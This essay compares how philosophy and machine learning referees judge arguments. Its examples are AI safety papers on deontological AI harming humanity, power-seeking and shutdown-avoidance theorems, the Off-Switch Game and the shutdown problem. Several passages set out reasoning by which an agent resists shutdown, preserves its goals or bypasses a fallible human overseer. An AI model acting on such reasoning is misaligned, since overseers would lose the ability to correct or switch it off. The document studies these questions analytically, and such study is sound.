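| General | Most kinds of research | Theoretical analysis or experiments, for example |
| Theory | Analyses and proofs | Correct mathematics and appropriate assumptions, with no need for experiments |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world need | A genuine use case, with methods and measures that suit it |
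| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too large to validate in one paper | Some combination of empirical, analytical and conceptual arguments |
| Negative Results | An understanding of why something fails or is impossible | Proofs, or conjectures backed by careful experiments, or both |

Despite its name, the Concept & Feasibility type at NeurIPS seems to be meant for ideas with some experimental support rather than for conceptual arguments. In *A choice of contribution types*, NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples, a new neural network design that did well on tests based on images of handwritten digits and an algorithm for fitting statistical models to large datasets. Both papers contain experiments. Referees are also meant to look for evaluations that suggest the idea's wider importance, and an April version of the NeurIPS handbook described the type as a high-risk idea "with preliminary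 results". A paper whose main contribution is a view about how researchers should think belongs in the position track. One of the three examples given for that track argues that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for reasoning about cause and effect.

Conceptual work gets into the main track more easily if its authors can turn it into mathematics. For example, a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. People disagree about which definition is right, but a referee can check the proof without taking sides. Formal models of power-seeking and shutdown use the same strategy.

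NeurIPS authors must also complete a checklist of 16 items, which referees use in their assessment. Five items cover experiments: whether others could reproduce the results, whether the code and data are available, how the authors set up the experiments, how they measured statistical uncertainty, and how much computing power they used. Authors can answer "not applicable" to all five for a conceptual paper, and this is generally no reason for rejection.

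Some of the other items would improve almost any argument. Authors have to confirm that the abstract and introduction claim no more than the paper establishes. They may mention a larger goal as motivation, such as preventing a catastrophe, if they make clear that the paper does not achieve it. They should also point out strong assumptions and consider what follows if these are false. They also have to say whether they have stated every assumption behind their theoretical results. This is close to a philosopher's demand for explicit premises, but NeurIPS words the item for theorems, so someone arguing in prose could reasonably skip it.

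NeurIPS warns area chairs that papers on unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment, reminds them that not every paper needs extensive computational experiments, and asks them to check whether referees are adapting the criteria to the type of contribution. How well this works depends on the area chairs, who have many papers to handle and may share the referees' preferences.

### Six objections from philosophy referees

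Written rules explain less about what referees require in philosophy. Ergo's rule that referees should evaluate papers, not improve them, doesn't specify what makes an argument good. Footnotes in published papers give more detail. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) credits anonymous referees for *Philosophical Studies* with six questions or objections.

His target is the hope that people can make AI safe by giving it good moral principles. Deontology is a family of moral theories on which an act can be wrong even if it has the best consequences. It looks like a promising source of principles because many versions of it strongly forbid harming people. D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI guided by such a theory might nevertheless threaten humanity. One of his routes to this conclusion starts from an argument against having children:

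1. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting someone.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of having a child, for that child, are not dramatically greater than the expected harms.
5. Therefore, having children is wrong.

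D'Alessandro needs to show only that an AI with deontological principles might accept this argument, whether or not it is right. He must also explain why the AI would interfere with people instead of just declining to help them have children, since most deontologists hold that each agent should follow the rules herself, not enforce them on others. He answers that the AI might expect people to use it later to create enormous numbers of new people, for instance by settling other galaxies. It might then act now to prevent its own future wrongdoing, and in the worst case kill or disable everyone who could use it this way.

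Several of the referees' objections concern this step. One is that an AI with such strict principles could destroy itself, so it may not be feasible to build one that follows them and keeps running. D'Alessandro replies that the principles might require it to keep running so that it can prevent wrongs by its own later versions. He adds that its developers might have made it unable to destroy itself, after earlier systems tried to shut down when nobody wanted them to.

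A related objection is that the AI might not consider itself responsible for its later versions or copies. A human deontologist seems to have no special duty to prevent her clone's crimes. D'Alessandro answers, in a footnote of several paragraphs, that a slightly modified system is like a patient after brain surgery, who is still the same person. A copy has much more in common with the original than a clone has, and some theories of personal identity would count the copy and the original as one person. Even a system that regarded its copies as separate might feel responsible for them, as a parent does for a child.

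He also answers, in the main text, the objection that if people force the AI to help them create new people, it may not be acting wrongly and so would have no wrongdoing of its own to prevent. He replies that he knows of no version of deontology that tells an agent to submit to coercion it can foresee and avoid. He is less sure about the case where people would replace the AI with a similar but more obedient successor, because it is unclear whether the AI should think of the successor as itself.

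D'Alessandro also imagines an AI that persuades people to stop having children. A referee asked whether deontology would permit this, since such persuasion might amount to manipulation. He answers that manipulation usually involves deception or pressure, that an extremely persuasive AI would not need to deceive anyone, and that nobody has a clear account of how much pressure is too much.

Two questions were about the scope of D'Alessandro's paper. Because it discusses theories on which a million deaths are no worse than one, he had to address a related but less extreme view. On that view, preventing enough cases of permanent paralysis can matter more than preventing one death, but preventing headaches never can, however many there are. He grants that this view would treat extinction as worse than a single death, but it is not a complete moral theory, so its safety depends on the theory people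 combine it with. The second question was whether building ethical AI is still worth trying if morality does not guarantee safety. He thinks it is, for instance in chatbots that people want to keep from lying or manipulating.

The referees' visible effect on the paper is mostly added text. D'Alessandro says that a referee prompted the note about paralysis and headaches, and he thanks two referees for comments that led to many improvements. He does not withdraw a claim in any of the six replies. This may understate what referees achieve, because an author who gives up a claim will usually delete it, and no footnote will then record the objection. Objections that led a journal to reject a paper do not appear in that journal either. A single paper also cannot show what is typical of philosophy, although the range of these objections is instructive.

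### Definitions, premises and counterexamples

Philosophers' arguments often depend partly on a definition, so referees have to check how the author uses it as well as whether it is clear. D'Alessandro defines a morally aligned AI as one whose behaviour is largely guided by rules that can assess almost any action and have a good claim to be called moral. An AI that follows a popular but false moral theory can therefore count as aligned. This helps him answer the objection that a morally aligned AI would by definition do only what is justified, so nobody could fairly call its actions unsafe.

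A referee might object that people who hope for moral AI want it to do what is really right, not what a respectable theory recommends. D'Alessandro also has a reply that does not depend on the definition. Before trusting an AI that proposed something terrible, people would have to be confident that its moral rules were correct, that training had instilled them, that the AI applied them properly, and that it approximated them well where it could not apply them directly. If each condition had an independent probability of 0.9, the probability that all four held would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

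He leaves another important term partly undefined. He says an AI is safe if it does not "unduly" harm or endanger people, but he does not say how much harm is undue. He avoids the problem by discussing only extreme harms, such as human extinction, which anyone would count as undue. Philosophy referees can accept a vague term if the argument relies only on its clear cases.

The conference forms have no separate score for definitions. NeurIPS comes closest in its guidance on theory papers, which suggests that authors explain the intuition behind a new mathematical definition. For other papers, a referee who wants a term defined has to raise the matter under clarity or quality. "Deception" is one term she might want defined. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann 2024) argues that artificial general intelligence could learn to act deceptively if developers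 train it like today's most capable models. A system might produce falsehoods because people rewarded them in training, or it might aim to give people false beliefs, and an experiment that demonstrated the former would not establish the latter. ICML tells referees to check whether experiments test the paper's hypotheses, which should lead a careful referee to this distinction even though the form does not mention definitions.

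Numbered premises make an argument easier to check. In D'Alessandro's argument against having children, premise 4 concerns expected benefits and harms, but premise 3 does not specify whether it concerns expected or actual ones. The conclusion follows only if both premises concern expected ones. He can easily repair this, and many deontologists would still recognise the repaired premise 3. But a similar shift in meaning can ruin an argument if a premise is plausible only in a sense that does not support the conclusion. NeurIPS says that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results. Numbered premises do the same for an argument by letting a reader reconstruct each inference and see where she disagrees.

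A machine learning theorist who proves something under an assumption has a correct result even if the assumption is false in practice, and NeurIPS asks referees to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. A philosopher usually has to defend the premises as true or at least plausible, though referees may accept some without a defence. For example, D'Alessandro simply assumes that people can give an advanced AI whatever moral principles they choose, much as a theorist would assume a condition for a theorem.

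Philosophy referees also give more weight to counterexamples. To show that an AI can behave immorally and still be quite safe, D'Alessandro imagines an abusive, dishonest chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who know not to take its insults seriously. He also imagines an AI that follows a recognised moral theory but is unsafe, because it maximises good consequences by sacrificing many human test subjects. If these cases are coherent, they refute the claim that safety and morality always go together, without anyone having to build either system.

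A machine learning referee would be less impressed by a merely possible case, and might also think the point too obvious to publish. NeurIPS expects a negative result to contradict a widely held belief. Its example of a result that fails to do so is a paper showing that a linear classifier, which separates data with a straight boundary, cannot separate data that need a curved one. That result is correct, clear and important, but it surprises nobody. D'Alessandro could answer that his broader conclusion is surprising, since many people hope that moral AI would be safe.

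### Prior work, novelty and usefulness

Conference organisers try to stop referees from rejecting papers over minor omissions. ICML tells them that citing all related work is difficult and often unnecessary, and that they should ask whether a missing source would change the paper's conclusions. NeurIPS wants referees who say a paper is not novel to give references. For its 2026 conference, referees should not reject a submission because of a comparison with work that appeared online after 1 March.

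These rules protect authors from vague complaints, but they don't help much when referees haven't read the relevant literature. NeurIPS explicitly tells referees to consider work outside machine learning only for use-inspired papers. The author of a general paper about deception could overlook decades of philosophical work on lying, and referees from machine learning might not notice. Philosophy referees can be just as unaware of recent experiments. But the question about paralysis and headaches shows that they know the neighbouring positions in their own field and expect an author to discuss a view even if it would not change the main conclusion.

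The two fields are closer on originality than one might expect. NeurIPS and ICML both accept a new combination of existing ideas as original. D'Alessandro takes his argument against having children from the philosopher David Benatar and others. He also draws on an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that common deontological principles imply people should do as little as possible. His own contribution is to ask what a powerful AI would do if it accepted such arguments. A conference could count this as a novel combination, though it might not meet the higher standard for the Concept & Feasibility and Negative Results types.

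Conference referees must consider whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use a paper's ideas. D'Alessandro offers developers a warning but no method. He considers making deontology safer by counting a harm as only about twice as important as an equal benefit, which could make having children permissible. But the more equally a theory treats harms and benefits, the less it resembles deontology, and he leaves the right balance open. A philosophy referee can accept a clearly stated problem as a sufficient contribution. Conference referees may too, since NeurIPS says that a paper reporting a negative result need not offer a remedy, but they will expect proofs or experiments to support the result.

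### Arguments about unrealistic systems

Machine learning researchers can fairly complain that some philosophers defend an argument against every objection except that nobody will build the system it describes. Part of this complaint applies to D'Alessandro. He lists four claims he is not making and answers many objections besides the ones he credits to referees. One such objection is that developers could add strict safety rules to whichever moral theory they chose. He replies that an AI that refused to take any risk of serious harm could do nothing, because nearly every action carries some risk. If it were instead allowed to take actions that were safe enough, it would need another way to choose between two forbidden options, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

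This is a good objection to a system that follows explicit rules, but today's chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing and feedback, and it is unclear whether they contain anything like a single moral theory with a fixed threshold for risk. D'Alessandro considers why people with deontological views do not try to end humanity. He suspects that most would doubt their theory if they learned that it condoned this, but he thinks people cannot rely on an AI to show the same common sense. A machine learning referee would probably ask for evidence. She could suggest giving several language models the argument against having children and recording whether they reject a premise, reject the conclusion or offer to act on it. The results would not settle how a much more powerful system would behave, but they would make one of his assumptions less speculative.

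A referee asked whether one of the systems in the paper was feasible, so philosophers do not ignore such questions. However, D'Alessandro could answer by describing ways someone might come to build it, without having to show that any of them was likely.

Whether this is a weakness depends on the conclusion. D'Alessandro's most cautious claim is that an AI governed by standard deontology "need not be especially safe". A coherent possibility is enough to support this claim, because it only denies a guarantee. The assumption that people can choose an AI's principles doesn't weaken it either, since, as he points out, moral alignment fails for another reason if they cannot. But he also calls a powerful AI guided mainly by one of these theories a worryingly dangerous prospect, and says his arguments cast doubt on moral alignment as a way to reduce existential risk. Possible cases alone give these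 claims much weaker support, because they concern how likely the danger is.

Philosophers can also reply that an abstract argument about any agent that follows a certain principle does not become obsolete when developers change how they build AI, whereas an experiment on a particular model may. However, readers have to work out for themselves whether a new system is an agent of that kind.

Conceptual papers at conferences have a similar problem if their authors tie them to current practice. When Ngo and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2022, "today's most capable models" were very different from those of 2026. They had posted five versions by September 2023 and added another in March 2024 and two more in 2025, after ICLR had published the paper. Authors can therefore keep revising an argument after peer review, though the dates do not show which changes referees prompted. Philosophers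 can also update a preprint, but readers will usually cite the journal's version.

### Experiments with undefined terms

Philosophers complain, equally fairly, that a machine learning paper may report a result about belief, deception or goals from careful experiments without explaining what the word means. For example, a probe used in the lie-detection methods that Levinstein and Herrmann criticised may track what most people accept instead of what the language model believes. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake if the two always matched in the data.

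Experimenters can reply that they define such terms by their tests. If "deception" in a paper means giving a false answer after having given the true one in another setting, other researchers can repeat the test without settling what deception really is. This is a reasonable start, but readers of the abstract will still take the word in its ordinary sense. Referees have a basis for objecting under the NeurIPS checklist, which requires a paper's claims to reflect how far its results can be expected to generalise. A referee can therefore ask the authors either to use a narrower word or to explain why the test measures deception in the ordinary sense.

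Experimenters can also point out that some useful results do not require a definition. The probes that failed on sentences containing "not" are poor lie detectors on any account of belief. A probe that passed the same test would be harder to interpret, because it might be tracking something that often accompanies belief but is not belief itself. Referees therefore have more reason to insist on a definition when authors claim to have detected belief or deception than when they report that a detector failed.

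## The same questions in both literatures: power-seeking and shutdown

Philosophers and machine learning researchers have both asked whether an advanced AI agent would seek power and whether it would let people switch it off. Comparing papers from the two fields on the same question shows what authors in each field examine and what they assume. The comparison is weaker evidence of how referees judge arguments, because authors usually choose their methods before any referee sees the paper.

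Worries about power-seeking usually rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems could both use more computing power, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early arguments for the thesis, in 2008 and 2012. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) found these arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and their paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* offers a mathematical model of an agent that divides resources among the regions of a simplified world.

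### Power-seeking as a theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which NeurIPS published in 2021, proved a more general result. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. Turner and colleagues ask which actions would be best under most of the rewards the agent might have, rather than under one fixed set of rewards.

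For example, suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a choice between outcomes B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. If the rewards for A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right with probability 2/3. The agent will therefore probably take the path that offers more options, even though nobody has given it a desire for options.

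Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the state where the agent chooses between B and C is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This average reward equals the probability of 2/3 above because the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Most other distributions would change the average but not the probability.

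The main theorem does not need independent rewards, because it counts the ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes instead. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. Going right is best in four of them and going left in two. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements favor it as go against it.

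They then consider an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. Suppose it can end up in either of two sets of long-run outcomes, and that relabelling the outcomes would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. They prove, roughly, that for most reward functions it is optimal to end up in the larger set. This applies to shutdown because a switched-off agent is stuck in one outcome, while a running agent can usually reach several. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is left with one final screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

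The theorem doesn't establish how large the majority is. With independent rewards and a thousand outcomes on the right, the agent would go right with probability 1,000/1,001, but the theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour going right as going left. The paper also acknowledges other limits. Its results cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe fully, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there, and the paper describes an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

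A philosopher would probably object most that Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, since developers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* goes further, arguing that we learn little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements of them. It also objects that Turner and colleagues defend a claim about avoiding shutdown when the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger one, and that feasible technical solutions might remove the danger they describe.

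### Power-seeking as a question about rational choice

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) starts by distinguishing two claims that Bostrom conflates, that resources would be useful to an agent and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to earn. Only the claim about pursuit predicts what an agent will do. Turner and colleagues also distinguish the two by proving separate results about which actions lead to power and which are optimal, but Gallow spends several pages on why people confuse them.

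His paper, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, is nearly as mathematical as theirs. It imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who always maximises expected utility. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Gallow treats these numbers as random and makes three assumptions about them:

- no world has a higher expected number than any other
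- each number is as likely to be a given amount above its average as the same amount below
- learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others

For some results he also assumes that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution.

Gallow lets Sia have preferences about how she gets a result as well as about the result itself. A world in which she takes resources by force differs from one in which she receives the same resources as a gift, and she might prefer either. He thinks earlier formal work, including Turner and colleagues', tends to leave out such preferences.

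On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one of them is seizing power. But Gallow finds some biases when Sia chooses among three or more acts or makes a series of decisions.

The first favours acts that leave less to chance. An act whose result is certain is worth one random number to Sia, while a coin flip between two worlds is worth the average of two. The average varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 if each number's is 1, so the coin flip is less likely to be either the best or the worst act available.

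Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Changing her desires leads to one world, and keeping them leads to whichever of two worlds she likes better. Gallow says only that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep them, but if the values she assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, by the same calculation as in the small case at the fork.

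Finally, Sia favours acts that leave her more choices later. If she sees five prizes in turn and can take only one, she will turn down the first with probability 4/5, assuming that she cares only about the prizes and likes each equally well on average. So Gallow and Turner agree about the fork.

They disagree about what it shows. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He uses a game to show that wanting options differs from wanting to survive. In each round, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. With up to five rounds, she has six possible plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. Gallow stipulates that she is equally likely to choose any plan, so she will probably risk her life in the first round.

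He also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that researchers need to find out empirically what future AI systems will want. Neither his paper nor the machine learning paper it answers contains experiments.

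Turner and colleagues examined how the structure of an environment makes some actions better than others, and mostly assumed that their definition captures what people fear about power. Gallow examined that fear and the steps from "useful" to "catastrophic", but he assumed very little about the decisions his hypothetical agent, Sia, would face, so his results are less informative about any particular decision. Both papers treat an agent's goals as if they were drawn at random. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, though he thinks it fair to suspect that training an agent for a task will make it want to do that task. Both papers passed review with this assumption largely undefended, which suggests referees in either field will accept an unrealistic premise if the author states it clearly and it is already common in the debate.

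The authors' backgrounds probably explain much of the rest. Turner and his co-authors worked in computer science, where researchers usually describe agents using Markov decision processes, so they would probably have done the same for any venue. Gallow wrote his paper during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, to get feedback. He thanks several people who work on AI risk, including Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They may have influenced the paper as much as its referees did.

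### Tarsney's reply

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the thesis against Gallow. Like Gallow, he assumes that agents maximise expected utility and treats their goals as random. But he drops the assumption that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. He requires only that the random process favours no outcome, rules out no pattern of likings, and has no real chance of producing an agent that likes everything equally. The agent at the fork still goes right with probability 2/3, because a process that favours no outcome gives each the same chance of being best.

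Tarsney defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent will choose the first position with probability 1.

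Gallow had already warned that results like these may be trivial. Power, defined as the ability to pursue one's ends, is of course useful if an agent gives up nothing to get it, but so are birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his proofs are elementary but thinks they have consequences. An agent that would certainly choose the more powerful position when doing so required no sacrifice would also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

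Tarsney also thinks his results support the claim that agents will tend to want to survive. Because a dead agent can no longer affect anything, a living one could produce roughly the same results by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. Gallow's results do not support the claim, because he treats a world where the agent dies as different from one where it lives and does nothing, and the agent might prefer the former. Who is right about survival therefore depends largely on whether an AI agent would care about its own acts and existence or only about their results. Tarsney says that an agent averse to seeking power would escape his strongest conclusion, but he suspects that someone ignorant of the agent's goals should think an attraction to power equally likely.

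His most important result, which limits his own side of the argument, is a proof that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

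| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds two outcomes perfect (1) and one worthless (0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Finds one outcome perfect (1) and two worthless (0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We can't tell which position offers more of the power that agents tend to seek without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

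This matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want such power, unless it expected to do very well anyway or would lose a lot by trying. But he thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for that much control. Power in his sense also need not come at anyone else's expense. If a group of friends would order whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggested, each friend has absolute power over the pizza.

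Tarsney and Gallow disagree about how strong a bias toward power-seeking must be to justify concern. Gallow stresses that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Tarsney says that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. No theorem will settle their disagreement, because it depends on how much risk people should accept.

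Other philosophers question single steps of the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad asks what the theorems imply about the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow had found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *Philosophical Studies* accepted both this paper and Sharadin's, so its referees evidently consider disputing one step enough for an article.

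### The Off-Switch Game

If agents do tend to avoid shutdown, researchers need to find out whether a different design would remove the tendency. In a 2015 workshop paper, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to change an agent's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. They found that, at best, the agent would be indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

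In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2017. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

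Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows what the action is worth, she will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

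Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait as the gap between waiting and its next-best choice. If U is the value of the action, this gap is the smaller of two quantities:

- E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), the good the robot would lose by switching itself off, here 6
- E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), the harm it would do by acting at once, here 8

A robot that defers to a human who always chooses correctly can expect to do at least as well as it would by acting immediately or switching itself off. It can expect to do better than either whenever it thinks the action might be good and might be bad. A robot that is certain what the action is worth gains nothing by waiting, and will prefer not to wait if it thinks the human might make a mistake.

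The robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Acting at once is worth 7, and waiting for her decision is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot should bypass her if she errs more than about 18 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues more realistically assume that people err less often when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. They give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

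A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want. But too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. The paper also notes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, get the information another way, and then decide for itself.

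Later technical papers relaxed the assumptions of the original off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes as typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human can observe everything the robot does.

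### Neth's two objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), also in *Philosophical Studies*, raises objections that these papers mostly don't discuss. The first is that AI agents might not value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their argument to a well-known theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since an agent can always ignore it. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Some philosophers, such as Lara Buchak, defend other rules for choosing under risk, under which an agent may sometimes prefer not to learn.

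Whether the robot waits for the human can depend on its decision rule. In the example above, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the human errs 20 percent of the time, waiting yields +10 with probability 0.48, −20 with probability 0.08, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 3.2, so a robot that maximises expected utility still waits. A cautious robot could instead start from the worst result and add each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It would value waiting at −20 + 20 × 0.92² + 10 × 0.48², or about −0.8, and would switch itself off.

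If the human never made mistakes, the cautious robot would still defer, because waiting would never be worse than either alternative, whatever the action's value. The choice of decision rule therefore matters most in the realistic cases where people are fallible. In this example, the cautious robot is useless, which is safer than disabling the switch, but it doesn't leave the decision to the human as the designers intended.

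Neth's second objection is that an agent that values learning may still not learn what people prefer. In the basic game, the human's choice reveals whether the action is good for her. But if the robot has a mistaken model of how people choose, it can treat every press of the off switch as a human error and learn nothing about its own errors. Here the philosopher developed a worry that the engineers already had, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed mistaken models as a subject for future work.

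The technical papers varied the human's reliability, the robot's beliefs and what the players can observe, but kept the standard account of a rational agent. Neth questioned whether an AI agent has to fit that account. We would expect this difference if philosophy referees care more about principles of rationality and machine learning referees care more about solving a well-defined model. But in his acknowledgements Neth thanks not only two anonymous referees and an editor but also an audience at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which supported the original paper. Some of the people best placed to defend the Off-Switch Game may therefore have heard his objections in person. Neth also wrote second, so he could concentrate on where the model fails, while the original paper had to show that it works at all.

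### One philosopher, two kinds of paper

Elliott Thornley's work comes closest to a controlled comparison, because he took one proposal about shutdown through both kinds of publication. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An object that does nothing, such as a doorstop, meets the first two conditions but not the third. An agent that makes a lot of money but fights off anyone who approaches the button meets only the third.

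Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to meet all three. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his assumptions, which include these:

- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available
- if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z
- it prefers higher chances of better results
- it plans by working out what it will do later and then choosing its best first step

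The list also includes a weak form of independence, a standard principle for comparing gambles. Under these conditions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses the button compares what it expects if the button is pressed with what it expects otherwise, and tries to bring about whichever it prefers. It will try to prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it thinks it would do better switched off.

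Making the agent indifferent to shutdown is a fragile solution. An agent that likes making paperclips might be indifferent between making 10 before an early shutdown and making 20 in a longer run. If the longer run would instead produce 21, the agent must prefer it to the early shutdown, because it prefers 21 paperclips to 20. It then has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thornley's theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with the button even when they have to give something up to do so.

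Critics can reject an assumption. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that philosophers and economists have disputed several, including the rule for planning ahead and the requirement that preferences be transitive. Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the principle that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People seem to violate it. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music will often be unable to rank them even if the law firm offers slightly more money. An agent that lacked a preference between shorter and longer runs in this way would not gain one just because one of the runs produced an extra paperclip. It could still prefer more paperclips to fewer in runs of the same length, so it could still be useful.

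A theorem about preferences does not show whether anyone can train such an agent. Thornley, Alexander Roman, Christos Ziakas, Leyton Ho and Louis Thomson studied this question in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* by training simple agents to move around small grids and collect coins. An agent could delay its shutdown, and so get a longer run, by reaching a button. The reward for coins shrank when the agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The best policy was therefore to choose between the two lengths at random and collect as many coins as possible in either case. The agents learned to do roughly this, whereas agents trained with an ordinary reward collected coins but did not vary their choice of length in this way.

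The experiment tests the step that the journal article left open, but the new paper relies on philosophical argument to interpret the results. Choosing at random does not show that an agent lacks a preference in Thornley's sense, because an indifferent agent might do the same. An agent that lacks a preference would keep choosing at random even when one of the runs became slightly better. It is also unclear whether a habit learned in a small grid would survive in a much more capable agent that understood what shutdown was and could plan around it. The paper presents its results as initial evidence.

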